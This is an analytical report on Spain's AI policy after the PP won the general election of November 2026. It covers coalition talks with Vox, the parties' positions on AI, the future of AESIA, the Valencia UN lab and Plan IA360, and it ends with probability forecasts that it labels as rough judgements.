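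Much of the text follows the government's line. The signatories write that self-regulation "is not enough", warn of power in "few hands" and describe new forms of colonialism based on personal data. Público's *Expertos internacionales respaldan la regulación de la IA frente a los tecno-oligarcas* (2026) presented the text as expert support for regulation and used Sánchez's word for the companies' owners, "tecno-oligarcas". Because the government appointed the council, its support is weak evidence that the government is right, even though its members are distinguished.

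The manifesto is more interesting where it goes beyond existing law. Gómez Navarro (2026), in *Responsible AI Manifesto*, lists three such demands:

- Independent experts should evaluate every high-risk system before anyone deploys it. Under the AI Act, most companies with high-risk systems outside regulated products may check their own compliance.
- Those who develop and deploy AI should be liable for the damage it does. The EU has updated its rules on defective products to include software, but in 2025 the Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability.
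- Public authorities should be able to suspend a system that escapes effective human control.

The first demand would be the most expensive because Europe would need many more qualified testers, and small companies would have to pay them or wait. It would also remove the weakest part of the present system, which lets the maker of a hiring tool decide whether the tool complies, even though the maker has a strong interest in launching it. Spain could have used its sandbox to test how long an independent evaluation takes and what it costs.

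Francesca Bria, an Italian expert on digital policy who sits on the council, gave an interview to mark the end of its two years of work. The headline of *Francesca Bria* (del Castillo, 2026) quotes her as saying that Spain has led the social approach to AI, but that this "no se puede dar por hecho" (cannot be taken for granted). As a council member, Bria was not a neutral judge of Spain's leadership. Events in parliament already supported her warning, since the AI bill and the social media bill had both lapsed that week and a new government could choose not to revive either of them.

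## The election of November 2026 and the future of the policy

The PP, led by Alberto Núñez Feijóo, came first in the general election of 29 November 2026 and can replace Sánchez if Vox supports it. On election night the PP had 132 of the 350 seats in Congress, Sánchez's PSOE 116 and Vox 52, according to Gulf News' *Spain election* (2026). Votes from Spaniards living abroad then moved one seat in A Coruña from the Galician nationalists to the PSOE, bringing it to 117, according to Elia's *El PSOE lidera el voto CERA y arrebata un escaño al BNG* (2026).

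The PP and Vox together have 184 seats, eight more than they need for a majority. Some outlets count 186 by including two deputies elected on a joint list of the PP and a regional party in Navarre. The right owes its majority to Vox, which has gained 19 seats since 2023 while the PP has lost five, so Feijóo needs Vox as a partner.

Sánchez conceded that night and announced his resignation as party leader the next day. The PSOE has begun to unite around Francina Armengol, the Speaker who received the Panel in Congress in April. Sánchez remains caretaker prime minister until a new government takes office, according to ABC News' *Conservative and far-right parties win Spain’s national election, defeating Sánchez* (2026). A Spanish caretaker government cannot send bills or a budget to parliament, so he cannot revive the AI bill or fund the larger parts of Plan IA360.

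### The coalition talks

Feijóo met Vox's leader, Santiago Abascal, on 2 December. The two agreed to leave the details to a small group of negotiators, who will settle a programme before discussing ministries. On 6 December Feijóo called a coalition with Vox his priority, as Elia (2026) reports in *Feijóo defiende un Gobierno con Vox y aleja su investidura*. He wants the programme ready before the new parliament convenes on 23 December.

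There is no date yet for the vote on a new prime minister. Feijóo thinks a vote before 6 January very unlikely, and the PP is aiming for 15 to 20 January. Vox had not said by 6 December whether it wanted ministries or would support a PP government without joining it. Qué!'s *Feijóo confirma el pacto PP Vox* (2026) reports that the PP and Vox teams were already working on a text, but Elia reports that their formal meetings had not begun. Neither account mentions AI as a subject of the talks.

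### What the parties said about AI

Housing, immigration and the cost of living dominated the campaign. El Salto's *La IA, gran ausente en los debates televisados y programas electorales* (2026) called AI the great absentee from the televised debates and the manifestos, which slightly overstates its absence from the manifestos. Ciberpoder.net's *Què proposen els partits del 29-N per a la IA* (2026) reviewed 845 pages by the ten main parties and found 516 proposals on AI, social media, data and digital rights. Vox made 16 of them, only four of which named a law, a figure, a public body or a deadline. One of those four concerned phones in schools and the other three concerned public administration.

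| Subject | PP | Vox |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI regulation | Help companies comply; cut taxes on AI investment | Fewer rules in general; nothing specific on AI |
| AESIA | Keep it, in a more supportive role | No known position |
| EU AI Act | Accepts that companies must comply with "the new rules" | No known position |
| The lapsed AI bill | No known promise to revive it | No known promise to revive it |
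| Children on social media | Minimum age of 14, with parental consent until 16 | No minimum age; no phones in classrooms |
| Data centres | Fix the problems that delay grid connections within 18 months | No concrete proposal |
| The Panel and the Global Dialogue | No known position | No known position |

The PP writes that AESIA will "accompany" companies and not merely police them. This is a change of tone more than of function, because the agency has so far mostly advised companies. The approach would matter more after December 2027, when the high-risk duties apply and AESIA has to decide whether to punish a company or give it more time.

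*De los derechos al rearme* (Del Castillo, 2026) describes a larger shift, in which the PP would move the focus of AI policy from safeguards and transparency to defence and tax cuts for business. The PP treats AI as a priority for the arms industry. The Panel is not allowed to study military AI, so a government with that priority would get less from its reports than Sánchez's did.

Vox wants Spain to "join the race" for AI but does not explain how. By contrast, Sánchez had told the Panel that Spain's ambition was not to take part in that race. Vox's *Programa económico y de vivienda* (2025) puts AI under the same heading as cutting regulation and making public administration more efficient. In *PP y Vox apenas abordan la IA en sus programas del 29N*, Bollero (2026) complained that neither party seemed especially worried about AI's effect on workers. This is an opinion column in a left-wing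 newspaper, but the manifestos contain little to contradict it.

Voting records add little evidence of either party's position. Congress never held a final vote on the AI bill, so neither party had to support or oppose the finished text. In the European Parliament, the PP belongs to the centre-right group that largely backed the EU AI Act in 2024.

### The UN and Washington

Neither party appears to have said anything about the Panel, Resolution 79/325 or the Valencia lab. Their wider views on foreign policy are the best available guide to their positions, but only a rough one.

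In its *Preambulo y principios y valores de Ponencia Politica* (2025), the PP complained that Spain had stopped being "a reliable international partner". In *Reconstrucción nacional* (2026), it called for foreign and defence policy to return to consensus, with debates and votes in Congress. Sánchez's cabinet approved the 3 million euros for the Valencia lab on its own, and he used a speech in New York to offer to host the Panel. If Feijóo applies the PP's proposal to small matters too, renewing the lab's funding would need a vote in Congress. Vox has campaigned for years against the UN's 2030 Agenda, a set of development goals, so it is unlikely to put political effort into another UN project.

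Relations with the United States will probably improve. Donald Trump called Sánchez's defeat "great news", and Abascal is an ally of Trump who attended his inauguration in 2025. Trump and Sánchez had clashed over military spending, Venezuela and the war in Iran. None of those disputes was about AI, but they left Sánchez with little goodwill in Washington to lose, so he risked less by attacking American technology companies than Feijóo would.

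### What a new government can change

| Commitment | Who can change it | End date or next test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Panel and its members | The General Assembly | Terms end on 11 February 2029; review of the Global Digital Compact in 2027 |
| EU AI Act | EU institutions, where Spain has one vote among 27 governments | Main high-risk duties from December 2027 |
| AESIA | The cabinet, within EU law | None |
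| Valencia lab | The UN runs it; Spain decides on new money | Probably May 2027 or May 2028 |
| Gigafactory bid | The cabinet, the EU and private investors | The EU competition |
| Children's rights coalition | The cabinet | None |
| Plan IA360 | The cabinet, and Congress for new laws and budgets | September 2027 |

Spain cannot dissolve the Panel. Román Orús keeps his seat whoever governs in Madrid, and the 40 members will not need Feijóo's approval for their 2027 report. A new government could refuse to give the Panel more money or meeting rooms, but this would matter only if other donors did the same. It could also side with the United States if the Assembly votes on the Panel's future after the review.

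EU law will bind the next government too. The AI Act gave governments until August 2025 to name supervisors and set penalties, and Spain still lacks a national law that does this in full. If the delay continues, the European Commission can take Spain to the EU's Court of Justice. Feijóo could weaken AESIA with a small budget or a cautious director. If he closed it, he would have to give its work to another authority.

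The election has made a national AI law easier to pass. As an organic law, the lapsed bill needed 176 votes, more than Sánchez's coalition had. The PP and Vox together have 184, and the PP and the PSOE have 249. The Socialists promised in their manifesto to pass the bill within a year, so Feijóo could get an AI law through Congress without Vox if he accepted something close to the old text. It is unclear whether he wants to give Sánchez's party that success.

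The Valencia lab is the institution most exposed to a change of government. Its two years of Spanish funding end in May 2027 if they run from the signing, or in May 2028 if they run from the lab's opening. The government does not seem to have published the agreement that would settle this. A new government could let the funding run out without cancelling anything or giving a reason. Vox is asking for 112 billion euros in cuts, according to Qué!'s *Investidura Feijóo-Vox* (2026). Closing the lab would save 3 million euros, less than 0.003% of that amount, but few people in Madrid would fight to keep it.

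Plan IA360 and the children's coalition are political choices. By 20 January, four of the plan's 12 months will have passed, almost entirely under a government campaigning for election or serving as caretaker. The plan's 600-million-euro voucher is the easiest large item to cut, though the PP also likes to help small firms and could relaunch it under another name. Membership in the coalition requires very little, so Feijóo can easily stay in it, and his party already wants age limits for social media.

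### The case that it was Sánchez's own policy

Once Sánchez leaves office, hardly anyone who could claim personal credit for the policy will remain in government to defend it. Sánchez offered to host the Panel, opened its meeting and introduced the term "techno-oligarchs", which the rest of his government repeated. Albares and López will leave with him. Héctor Gómez, the ambassador who negotiated Resolution 79/325, may also be replaced, because he is a former Socialist minister and new governments in Madrid often replace political appointees.

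Parliament had also done little to entrench the policy. Congress lent the Panel a room but passed no AI law. Diario de León's *Sánchez apuesta por una regulación estricta de la IA* (2026) covered Sánchez's call in September for a "gran acuerdo de país" (great national agreement) on AI, but no agreement was reached before the election. A successor can therefore drop the subject by no longer giving speeches about it.

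### The case for continuity

Italy is the best evidence on the other side, because it suggests that a right-wing government can be on good terms with Washington and still regulate AI. Giorgia Meloni leads a right-wing coalition, gets on well with Trump, and congratulated both the PP and Vox on their result. Her government nonetheless passed a national AI law, and Italy voted for the Panel's members in February.

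Feijóo would also have local reasons to keep the AI bodies Sánchez set up. AESIA has its headquarters in Galicia, which Feijóo governed for 13 years. The PP governs the region where the Valencia lab is located, and regional leaders rarely want to lose a UN office. Britain's AI Safety Institute continued after the prime minister who founded it left office, although it had far more money and staff than either Spanish body.

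Career diplomats will carry on some of the work without much direction. The EU's 27 countries usually agree on a common position for UN negotiations, which Spanish officials help to write. But Spain will offer to host meetings or draft resolutions only if a minister or prime minister cares about the subject.

The two cases mostly concern different parts of the policy. The first is convincing on speeches, plans and new offers to the UN, and the second on law and existing agencies.

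### Forecasts

Everything in this table is a forecast, and the percentages are rough judgements.

| Forecast | Chance |
| --- | --- |
| Feijóo is prime minister by the end of February 2027 | 90% |
| AESIA still exists at the end of 2027 | 95% |
| Spain has a national AI law with penalties by the end of 2027 | 45% |
| Spain gives the Valencia lab new money when the first contribution runs out | 35% |
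| Spain votes with most EU countries if the Assembly votes on the Panel's future in 2027 | 85% |
| The government still uses the name Plan IA360 in September 2027 | 5% |
| Spain formally leaves the children's coalition by the end of 2027 | 10% |

The 35% estimate for the lab is the least certain. It is too high if the PP gives Vox the foreign ministry or the ministry that pays for the lab, and probably too low if regional politicians in Valencia ask for the lab to stay. The estimate for a national law depends on whether the Commission puts pressure on Spain and how soon Feijóo can pass a budget, since a new government will send more urgent bills to Congress first.
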